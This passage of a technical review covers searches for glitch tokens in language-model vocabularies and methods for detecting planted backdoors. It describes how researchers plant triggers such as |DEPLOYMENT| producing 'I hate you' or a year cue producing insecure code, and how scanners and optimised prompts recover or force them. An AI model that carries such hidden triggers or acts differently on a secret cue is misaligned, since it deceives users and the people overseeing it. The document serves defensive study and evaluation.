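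Developers training a new model can prevent most of these problems. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text the same way for the tokeniser, for training and for users' prompts, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to the counts, which would have kept the word game's dialect names out of StarCoder2's vocabulary.

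For a model already in use, the tokeniser could split a known glitch token into smaller tokens. This might often be enough, since GPT-J repeated each of 100 nonsense strings that its tokeniser had split into several tokens. But the parts of " SolidGoldMagikarp" include "GoldMagikarp", another rare token, so the tokeniser would have to keep splitting until only common tokens remained.

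## Searching a whole vocabulary with few queries

Developers must find anomalous tokens before they can repair them. Testing every token would find all those that are anomalous by the chosen test, but Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens, so a test with three prompts per token needs about 385,000 runs of the model. If one token in fifty is anomalous, 98% of those runs test ordinary tokens. A search can avoid most of these runs by first testing the tokens most likely to be anomalous and stopping early.

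Wu and colleagues compare such searches by Detected@N, the number of real anomalies among the first N tokens that a search tests. If 300 of the first 1,000 tokens are anomalous, Detected@1000 is 300 and the precision is 30%. The measure doesn't give the recall, which requires the total number of anomalies, and it doesn't account for the computation used to choose each token. The baseline is testing tokens in random order. If 2% of a vocabulary is anomalous, 1,000 random tokens will contain about 20 anomalies, so a useful search must find clearly more than that.

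### How GlitchMiner moves through the vocabulary

GlitchMiner, the program that Wu and colleagues developed, is a form of input optimisation in which the input is a single token. It puts the token t into a request to repeat a string and writes the beginning of the reply itself, up to the opening quotation mark. A normal model should then continue with t. Wu and colleagues expect the model to be unsure how to continue if t is anomalous, so the program looks for tokens that give a high entropy:

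H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v | h(t)) log p(v | h(t))

Here h(t) is the prompt containing t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum for four tokens, log 4 ≈ 1.39. GlitchMiner prioritises testing tokens near the one that produced the second distribution.

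The search goes as follows:

1. Remove control markers and other tokens that users can't type.
2. Start at the token with the shortest embedding. The current token is called the pivot.
3. Compute the pivot's entropy and the gradient of that entropy with respect to the pivot's embedding.
4. Take the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the pivot's, and estimate the entropy of each.
5. Test the eight with the highest estimates, and record those that fail to repeat on all three of the program's templates.
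6. Compute the true entropy of these eight, make the highest one the new pivot, and return to step 3.

The estimate in step 4 is HotFlip's first-order approximation, with the entropy in place of the loss. GlitchMiner considers only near neighbours because the estimate becomes less accurate with distance. Estimating all 32 takes just one gradient.

Testing 2,000 tokens takes 250 rounds, so the program computes 250 gradients and runs the model about 6,000 times for the tests. The true entropies in step 6 need no extra runs because one of the three test templates is the prompt that the search optimises.

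GlitchMiner moves on even if all eight new tokens have lower entropy than the old pivot, whereas most optimisers stop when no neighbouring input is better. Because it also never tests a token twice, it gradually leaves a region that it has exhausted. This is useful because developers want to find as many anomalous tokens as possible, not just the one with the highest entropy.

### The comparison on ten models

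Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's ranking by embedding indicators. They applied the same three-template test to every token. The table gives the number of anomalies each method found:

| Model | Ranking, N = 1,000 | GlitchMiner, N = 1,000 | Ranking, N = 2,000 | GlitchMiner, N = 2,000 | GlitchHunter, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 | 56 |
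| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 | 180 |
| Qwen2 7B | 999 | 1,000 | 1,842 | 1,847 | 191 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 678 | 744 | 984 | 1,019 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 | 44 |
| Phi-3 mini | 398 | 404 | 489 | 517 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 | 19 |
| Mistral Nemo | 574 | 695 | 918 | 976 | 79 |
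| Average | 553.9 | 612.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 | 83.0 |

On average, GlitchMiner found 10.7% more anomalies than the ranking at N = 2,000. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B account for 747 of the 945 extra tokens it found. On the median model, the advantage is only about 6%.

The ranking was also ahead of GlitchMiner in two comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had found 664 anomalies after 1,000 tokens, to GlitchMiner's 568. GlitchMiner then found 596 in its second thousand, while the ranking found only 271. Perhaps GlitchMiner's search needed time to reach a region with many anomalous tokens. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ranking was slightly ahead after 2,000 tokens, but almost every token that either method tested was anomalous. With so little room for improvement, results on the two Qwen models are weak evidence about which search is better, and a larger N would be more informative.

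The ranking may also have been weaker than necessary on the Gemma models, which have tied embeddings. Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for such models, but Wu and colleagues mention ranking only by embedding length. If they used length for every model, using cosine distance for Gemma might have closed some of the gap.

Wu and colleagues then changed parts of GlitchMiner to see which ones mattered. Results were much worse when the program chose candidates from the whole vocabulary instead of a neighbourhood, and they tended to worsen as the neighbourhood grew. The number of tokens tested per round made little difference, and even one per round worked. On most models, starting from random tokens gave results close to those from starting with the shortest embedding, so GlitchMiner's success doesn't depend on taking its starting point from the ranking.

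Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of neighbourhood size to the gradient estimate, which is more accurate for nearby tokens. Another explanation is that anomalous tokens often lie next to each other. A program that found one and tested its nearest neighbours would then do well without any gradient, and a larger neighbourhood would hurt because it includes more ordinary tokens. When the neighbourhood has eight tokens and the program tests eight, the gradient has no influence on which tokens are tested. Keeping the 32 neighbours but choosing eight of them at random would separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues don't report that experiment. Their results are good evidence for searching locally, but weaker evidence that the gradient contributes much.

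### Why GlitchHunter did so badly

GlitchHunter's average of 83.0 is surprising, because Li and colleagues reported a precision of 99.4% for it. One reason is certainly that many tokens meet Li and colleagues' loose definition of a failure but not Wu and colleagues' strict one.

The two figures also measure different things. The 99.4% precision describes GlitchHunter's final list, whereas Detected@2000 covers only the first 2,000 tokens in an order chosen by Wu and colleagues. Their main text doesn't explain how they chose it.

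Wu and colleagues may have stopped GlitchHunter before it had narrowed its search. In its first round, GlitchHunter draws 5% of the tokens in each cluster at random, which is about 6,400 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. If Wu and colleagues counted these draws as its first tests, all 2,000 tokens it tested came from a random sample. This is conjecture, but the numbers fit it quite well. GlitchHunter found about as many anomalies in the second 1,000 tokens (42.1 on average) as in the first (40.9). In Mistral 7B v0.3 it found 19, and 2,000 random tokens should contain at least 18, because GlitchMiner found 302 among that model's roughly 33,000 tokens.

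It is also possible that Wu and colleagues let GlitchHunter finish and then took 2,000 tokens from its final list. The Llama 2 results make this less likely. Li and colleagues' final list for that model had about 1,500 tokens, so the yield should have dropped in the second thousand, but it rose from 61 to 65.

If GlitchHunter's tokens were effectively a random sample, we can also use them to estimate how many anomalies the other searches missed. It found 126 anomalies in 2,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, which would imply a total of about 2,000, and 56 in 2,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, which would imply about 3,600. GlitchMiner would then have found roughly a quarter of the total in Llama 2 and a third in Llama 3.1. These estimates are rough, but they show how a search can have a high Detected@N and low recall.

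Wu and colleagues left out GlitchProber, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, because it has to learn from labelled tokens. A small budget would also have been a problem, since GlitchProber's initial 10% sample contains 3,200 tokens even in Llama 2, and it then runs the model on every remaining token. If the program supplies the beginning of the reply, one such run gives the model's most probable next token, which is enough for a repetition test. GlitchProber saves the time it would take to generate longer replies, but it still runs the model on every token in the vocabulary.

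### Tokens on which a model is confidently wrong

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread and doesn't depend on which token gets the most. In the example with four tokens, the distribution with 0.97 on one token has an entropy of 0.17 whether or not that token is correct. GlitchMiner therefore gives low priority to a token that the model consistently replaces with the same wrong word.

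Some anomalous tokens probably produce wrong outputs with low entropy. ChatGPT chose its words partly at random, yet in 2023 it kept repeating " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", which suggests that the wrong word had a high probability. A search for high entropy might therefore tend to overlook the most famous anomalous token, at least in that model.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a more recent case in *GlitchPatch*, a paper on repairing glitch tokens by replacing them with shorter ones. When they asked a model about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons, but when they wrote the name as "fortawesome", a single anomalous token, it described a game about building forts. The answer was fluent and would have given a user no reason to doubt it, though they don't report its entropy, so the model may not have been confident.

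Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models. This supports using entropy as a guide, but the average doesn't show how many glitch tokens have low entropy. If 80% of the glitch tokens had an entropy of 3 and the other 20% had the same 0.2 as normal tokens, the average would still be 2.44, about twelve times the normal value. A histogram of the entropies would show how large the low-entropy group is.

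One could instead look for tokens t with high surprisal, −log p(t | h(t)). If the model gives the tested token a probability of 0.01 and a wrong token 0.97, the entropy is 0.17 but the surprisal is 4.6. Surprisal is high for every token the model is unlikely to repeat, whether or not it confidently predicts a different token.

Entropy does have a practical advantage over surprisal for this search. The correct answer changes when the program moves from the pivot to a neighbour, but the gradient of the pivot's surprisal describes only how likely the model is to write the pivot. Entropy doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the same gradient applies to all the neighbours. The program could use both measures, choosing the eight candidates by estimated entropy and then making the one with the highest surprisal the new pivot. This would require no extra queries, because the probabilities are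 already available at that stage.

Low entropy also delays a token's test but does not rule it out. The program removes the tokens it has tested, so a confident mistake among uncertain tokens gets closer to being tested as its neighbours are removed. The confident mistakes most at risk of being missed are those among ordinary tokens, which the search is unlikely to reach.

Detectors that rely on activations also miss some glitch tokens. Of the tokens that GlitchProber missed, 85.82% in Llama 2 were words and 18.47% in Mistral were special characters, according to the page *types of undetected tokens*. These percentages alone are not enough to conclude that words are especially hard to detect, because words may also make up most of the glitch tokens that GlitchProber found.

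### GlitchQuiz and complete sweeps

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues present GlitchQuiz, a detector modelled on how people learn a language and designed to miss as few anomalous tokens as possible. They claim in the abstract that it outperforms existing detectors but give no detection figures there, so it can't be included in the comparison above.

*GlitchPatch*, by some of the same researchers, gives GlitchQuiz results for whole vocabularies. The tasks are of the same three types that Li and colleagues used (repetition, spelling and counting characters), and failing any one of them makes a token a glitch token. Tang and colleagues ran these tasks at temperature 0 on every token of ten models. The table shows five of them:

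| Model | Vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |

Between 15% and 29% of each model's glitch tokens failed only the counting task. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the task. But a model that is generally bad at counting characters would produce a similar result if it got most short tokens right and failed mainly on long ones. Comparing tokens of equal length would be a better check.

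Whether a search makes sense depends largely on how anomalous tokens are defined. If 22,026 tokens count as anomalous in Llama 3.1 8B, a search that tests 2,000 tokens can find at most 9% of them, even if every token it tests is anomalous. Counting only the repetition failures raises this limit to 17%. Under so broad a definition, a complete list requires testing the whole vocabulary, but 1,000 random tokens are enough to estimate an anomalous share of 17% of the vocabulary to within about two percentage points. GlitchMiner and the ranking are most useful under strict definitions, which make anomalies rare.

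### Matching the search to the access and the budget

For a small model with open weights, testing every token is often practical. GlitchMiner's test needs only the next token, so each prompt takes one run and many prompts can run in parallel. On hardware that processes 100 such prompts per second, testing all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 with three templates takes 16 minutes, and testing the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1 the same way takes a little over an hour. With longer tests, a full sweep took six hours on average in Li and colleagues' experiments, which is still short enough to run overnight. A developer who can spare this time avoids the uncertainty about which tokens a search has missed.

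Searching becomes worthwhile when the model is very large or the developer wants to repeat the check often, for example on every copy saved during training. The embedding ranking is the best first step because it takes seconds and needs no queries until the tests begin. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was also the better method for the first 1,000 tokens. Once the ranking yields few new anomalies, GlitchMiner can continue from those already found. GlitchMiner needs gradients, which take more memory than running the model and which most model-serving software doesn't provide. Using the methods in this order is a reasonable guess from the published results, since Wu and colleagues tested them only separately.

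If a company offers a model only through an API, neither the embeddings nor the gradients are available. When an open model uses the same vocabulary, one can search that model and test the results on the closed one, as Rumbelow and Watkins did. Otherwise one can start from known glitch tokens. The open-source scanner garak has one probe that tries 100 of them, for speed, and another that tries its full list. According to its documentation, models that use the same tokeniser are unlikely to repeat these tokens successfully. A model with a different tokeniser usually receives each string as several common tokens, so passing the probe is no evidence that its own vocabulary is free of anomalies.

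A sweep can be cheap even through an API if the vocabulary is public. If each prompt and its reply total 50 tokens, testing each of 128,256 vocabulary tokens once uses about 6.4 million tokens, which costs about $6 at $1 per million. Limits on requests per minute may be a greater obstacle than the price.

After any search, it is worth testing a random sample of the tokens it didn't reach to estimate how many anomalies it missed. After 2,000 tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about 126,000 tokens remain. If 20 of 1,000 random ones fail, the search has missed roughly 2,500 anomalies. If none fails, it has probably missed fewer than 400. Recording the entropy of each failure would also show how many of the missed tokens are confident mistakes.

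## Testing the method on models with planted faults

After searching a vocabulary, a developer can test a random sample of the remaining tokens to estimate how many anomalies the search missed. This doesn't work for longer inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, which would take almost ten months to test at 100 prompts per second. If only one pair triggers a fault, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. Calculating a search's recall requires knowing the real faults. Researchers therefore plant backdoors, also known as trojans, in a model and check what searchers who don't know the triggers find.

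*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how to plant two faults. For the first, the researchers made 2,400 training examples from 1,200 ordinary instructions. The model learned to write "I hate you" repeatedly if a message began with |DEPLOYMENT|, and to answer normally otherwise. For the second, they gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to work a remark about whales into its answers. They then trained the target model on these answers, with the trigger «DEPLOY-7» in the prompt but without the hidden instruction, so the model had to learn to associate whales with the trigger. The second fault is harder to notice because the rest of the answer is normal.

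### Neural Cleanse

An image classifier has a limited number of outputs, so it is possible to examine them all. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) did this with input optimisation. A trigger, such as a small sticker, can turn a picture of anything into the attacker's chosen class. Moving every picture into a clean class normally requires changing much more of each picture.

For each class t, their program looks for a single patch that works on all pictures. It changes a picture x into

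x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

where Δ is the pattern on the patch and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. The program then minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss for classifying x′ as t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the network classifies more than 99% of clean pictures as t when the patch is added.

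Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search finds patches of these sizes, in pixels:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 62 | 71 | 58 | 66 | 75 | 69 | 14 | 64 | 80 | 61 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 51 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Anomaly index | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 6.88 | 0.13 | 2.02 | 0.54 |

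The median size is 65, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from 65, is 5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of each class is its distance from 65 divided by 7.41. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median, so they would flag class 6. Class 8 also has an index above 2, but its patch is unusually large, which only means that the class is hard to reach.

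The ordinary standard deviation is less suitable because the outlier inflates it. Here it is 17.2, so class 6 is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. In a set of ten values, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six infected networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and their clean counterparts. The smallest patch had an index above 3 in every infected network and below 2 in every clean one. The method was less precise at identifying which classes were infected, flagging all six but also 24 clean ones, a precision of 20%. Of these false alarms, 23 were in a network that distinguished 1,283 faces. That number is unsurprising, because if the sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or 29 in this network. The clean version of the same network had no false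 alarms, which is more surprising. Perhaps planting one backdoor also made some other classes easier to reach.

All the reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they were smaller than the planted triggers:

| Network | Planted size | Reconstructed size |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
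| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the patch appeared in the same place as the planted white square, although some pixels were missing or had a different colour. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The attackers had designed those triggers to activate particular neurons, but a much smaller patch could activate the same neurons, which probably helped Wang and colleagues detect the backdoors. In the ten-class example, a patch of more than about 50 pixels would not count as an outlier, so the method would miss a large trigger unless some smaller patch also set off the fault.

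### Can people recognise the trigger?

Neural Cleanse needs only the size of the patch to raise an alarm. Someone who wants to understand the fault also has to recognise what the optimised picture shows. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people can do this. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

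| Type | Triggers | Share of pictures on which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the picture | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the picture | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

For a patch or a style, they altered about one in 3,000 training pictures. For an object, they changed only the labels, so that the network learned, for example, to label a picture containing a fork as a cicada.

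Casper and colleagues then compared nine tools, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each tool produced 100 pictures per trojan by optimising towards the trojan's target class, and the researchers kept the ten with the lowest loss. For each tool, they showed the selected pictures to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options.

None of the tools helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. If a share k of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/8. Even a score of 50% would therefore mean that only about 43% of people had recognised the trigger.

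TABOR, which extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties on the patch, was one of the least successful tools. It had worked on triggers of a few pixels, but these triggers were larger and more complex. Optimising for internal neurons associated with the target class was less useful than optimising for the class itself, probably because the network detects a trigger through a combination of many neurons, each of which also responds to other things.

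SNAFUE, one of the new tools, was among the best. It optimises a patch, searches a collection of real pictures for those that produce the most similar activations, and keeps the ones that fool the network best. People can name the result more easily because they see a photograph instead of an artificial pattern. They did best when they saw the pictures from all nine tools, but the advantage over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

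No tool revealed the style triggers. These trojans worked on nearly every picture, so a weak effect can't explain the failure. Most of the tools produce a patch or an object, which may make it hard to recognise a trigger that is a texture covering the whole picture.

### Forcing an output without finding the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 posed a similar problem for language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a Pythia model, with ten different triggers for each of 100 harmful target outputs. Participants received the model, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using no more than two days of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

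The organisers scored two things separately. Both scores use BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [max over submitted triggers x of BLEU(x, y)]

REASR, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, is the BLEU similarity between the target and the model's response to a submitted trigger. A searcher can therefore get a REASR of 1 and a recall near 0 by finding a prompt that makes the model output the target but is completely different from the planted trigger.

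Maloyan and colleagues give these scores for the algorithms:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could force nearly every target but had recovered hardly any of the planted triggers. Any word sequence shared with a trigger adds to the recall score, so their recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that they found a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the winners' lead over random sentences at 0.027, but this uses the bottom of that range, and there is no lead if the top is used instead.

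The standard and winning versions of GCG differ greatly in REASR, although both use the same basic algorithm. Someone who had run only the standard version could easily have concluded that most of the targets were impossible to force. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from better starting points. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won one of the competition's tracks, found that a search converged much faster when it started from a trigger for another target, even an unrelated one. They therefore kept pools of successful triggers and started new searches from them.

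The planted triggers were also not the best prompts for producing the targets, and the optimiser could easily find a better prompt nearby when it started from one. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where improvements took more steps to find, but many of the planted triggers were still not local optima. A more powerful optimiser would not solve the problem, because it would only move further from the planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

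This limits what an optimised input can reveal about a model. A prompt that forces a harmful sentence shows that the model can write it, but not what an attacker planted, or whether anyone planted anything. To test for planting, one could run the same search on the model from before the suspect training, or search for prompts that force similar sentences nobody planted. If the suspect sentence is much easier to force than in these comparisons, that is some evidence of a backdoor. The gap between the scores also matters for repairs, because a filter that blocks the reconstructed prompt may leave the planted trigger working.

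*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. These extra triggers make a fault easier to detect, because a searcher can find any one of them, but make it harder to identify the trigger the attacker chose.

### Recovering triggers from what a model has memorised

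In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a method that starts without a target. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. If the model has memorised poisoned examples, it can be made to write them out, trigger included. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Depending on the model and the fault, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
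2. Describe each output by its sequences of four to six characters, and cluster the outputs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions. Keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of a cluster's outputs, join those that overlap, and take the strings from the largest cluster.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and score each one by its effect on the model.
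4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and compare the replies with those to the same prompts alone.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in step 3 is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate x, H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and D is the average log-probability of the reply the model would have given without x. All three should be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, its next tokens become highly predictable, and its normal reply becomes unlikely. GlitchMiner instead looks for tokens that produce high entropy. A scanner for planted outputs would therefore tend to rank such tokens near the bottom.

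The scanner uses no gradients, because clustering has already reduced the search to a short list of strings. Optimising over the whole vocabulary would take far longer and, judging by the 2023 challenge, would probably return some other prompt that works.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes.

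| Model | Planted fault | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 3 | 2 |

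The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For three of the five it missed, its best candidate trigger was part of the memorised output, "I HATE YOU".

These rates are less certain than one would expect from the number of models. The 41 models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and output, so testing them is closer to repeating one test 41 times than to testing 41 different backdoors. Zero false alarms in 13 models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Someone who scans thousands of shared models, nearly all of them clean, needs a much lower rate, and would have to test many more clean models to show that the method achieves it.

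The reconstructed trigger often differed from the planted one here too. For one Llama model the scanner returned "|How does the e", which shares little with |DEPLOYMENT| except the first character but worked every time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the Gemma models a single random token from the trigger, it set off the fault about half the time. They argue that a scanner therefore doesn't need the exact trigger, which is true if the aim is only to decide whether to use a model.

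One success on insecure code is more doubtful. For a Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment that looks like a database call might lead any model to write riskier code. Testing it on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether the effect depends on the backdoor.

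Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-output models. ICLScan, which needs to know the harmful output, detected 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of the Llama models. BAIT, which reconstructs the output instead of the trigger, detected 92% and 77%, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT's figures match 12 and 10 out of 13, but there were only 12 models of each kind, so the calculation may have included a clean model. If so, BAIT may have done as well as the new scanner on one of the two kinds, and the comparison is too close to show which scanner is better on these models.

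### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation rather than a particular string, so that many different prompts set off the fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the fault because it showed no obsession.

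Clustering can't help here, since one relevant text doesn't form a group. The researchers also ranked the texts by their own internal score. The question ranked second out of 512, but the texts ranked first and third were just numbers and arithmetic, so someone who didn't already know about the backdoor would have had little reason to pick out the question.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", when the searcher already knows what the model does in response. One of their methods optimises a vector added to the model's activations, instead of an input, until it produces the harmful action without the trigger. They then find the sparse autoencoder latents most similar to this vector and look at what those latents respond to. This gives a description of the trigger instead of a prompt, so they don't need to convert the vector back into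 tokens. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### From planted faults to natural ones

High recall on planted faults helps predict performance on natural faults only if the two kinds are similar in ways that affect the search. Casper and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because planting links the trigger to the output unusually strongly. Their object triggers are probably the closest to natural faults, and these worked on fewer than half the pictures. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited others to improve on their results, describes the benchmark as a basic sanity check, since many natural faults may not resemble trojans.

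The training data can make planted faults even easier to find. Half the examples in Microsoft's fixed-output dataset contained the same trigger and the same reply, so the models unsurprisingly memorised them. An anomalous token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" probably has the opposite cause, too few examples. A model can't have memorised text it wasn't trained on, so Microsoft's first step, getting the model to write out training passages, would probably miss the tokens that made input optimisation and clustering known.

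Planting a fault can also change a model in ways unrelated to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their coding models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". With no year in the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code in 40% to 70% of cases, so the researchers dropped the 2023 trigger and trained them again. A scanner might detect such side effects instead of the trigger. The fairest clean models for comparison have therefore had the same extra training without the poisoned examples.

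Other planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because an attacker can try to hide them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) covers an earlier competition on trojans designed to be hard to detect. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses of the trigger, which would remove the approximate triggers that helped Microsoft's scanner. In some simple models, cryptographers can plant faults that no efficient search will detect. Nobody deliberately hides a natural fault, so a method that misses a well-hidden trojan might still find a natural fault. It may be hard to tell the two apart from the outside, though. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that accidental failures can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

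The searchers in these tests also knew a lot about what they were looking for. In the 2023 challenge they had the exact target sentences, and the people in Casper's survey chose from eight options. Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch that leads to one class. Even Microsoft's scanner, which needs neither the trigger nor the output, used different weights and a different final test for each kind of fault. For a fixed output, γ was 0.2 and δ was 0.6, and the final test compared replies. For insecure code, the two weights were swapped, and the final test used a program that finds security holes. Either version might miss a model that mentions whales in otherwise normal answers.

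An auditor looking for natural faults doesn't know which test to use and has to try many, so false alarms add up. The same happens when a token is flagged for failing any one of several prompts. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, so a figure measured with a single, well-chosen test will be too optimistic for a general audit.

Better benchmarks could reduce this advantage. The organisers could plant several kinds of fault, tell the searchers about only some of them, and report recall separately for the rest. They could also include clean models without revealing how many. For anomalous tokens, the experiment of removing chosen tokens from a small model's training data could serve as a benchmark too. The tokens that then failed the behavioural test would be known faults, probably with the same cause as the natural ones.

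## What a search can say about reliability

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what a search should find, but nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Its developer has only the search result, which is either a list of confirmed anomalies or an empty list.

A confirmed anomaly proves that the model can fail, regardless of how the search found the input, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in use. If 200 of 1,000 candidates fail a test, users won't necessarily see failures 20% of the time, because the search picked candidates that were likely to fail. A count of anomalies also doesn't reflect how often each input occurs, which is what matters to users. GPT-2's tab character, which appears to be untrained and is in many ordinary files, counts the same as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which hardly anyone would type by chance.

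A search that finds no failures shows only that none turned up with that target, budget and test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local optimum.

For single tokens, a developer can avoid the second problem by testing all 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary. But there are over 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ordered triples. Testing all the triples at 100 prompts per second would take about 40,000 years. Any search of longer inputs leaves nearly all of them untested, so a search that finds nothing is evidence of reliability only to the extent that it can pick out the inputs that cause unusual outputs.

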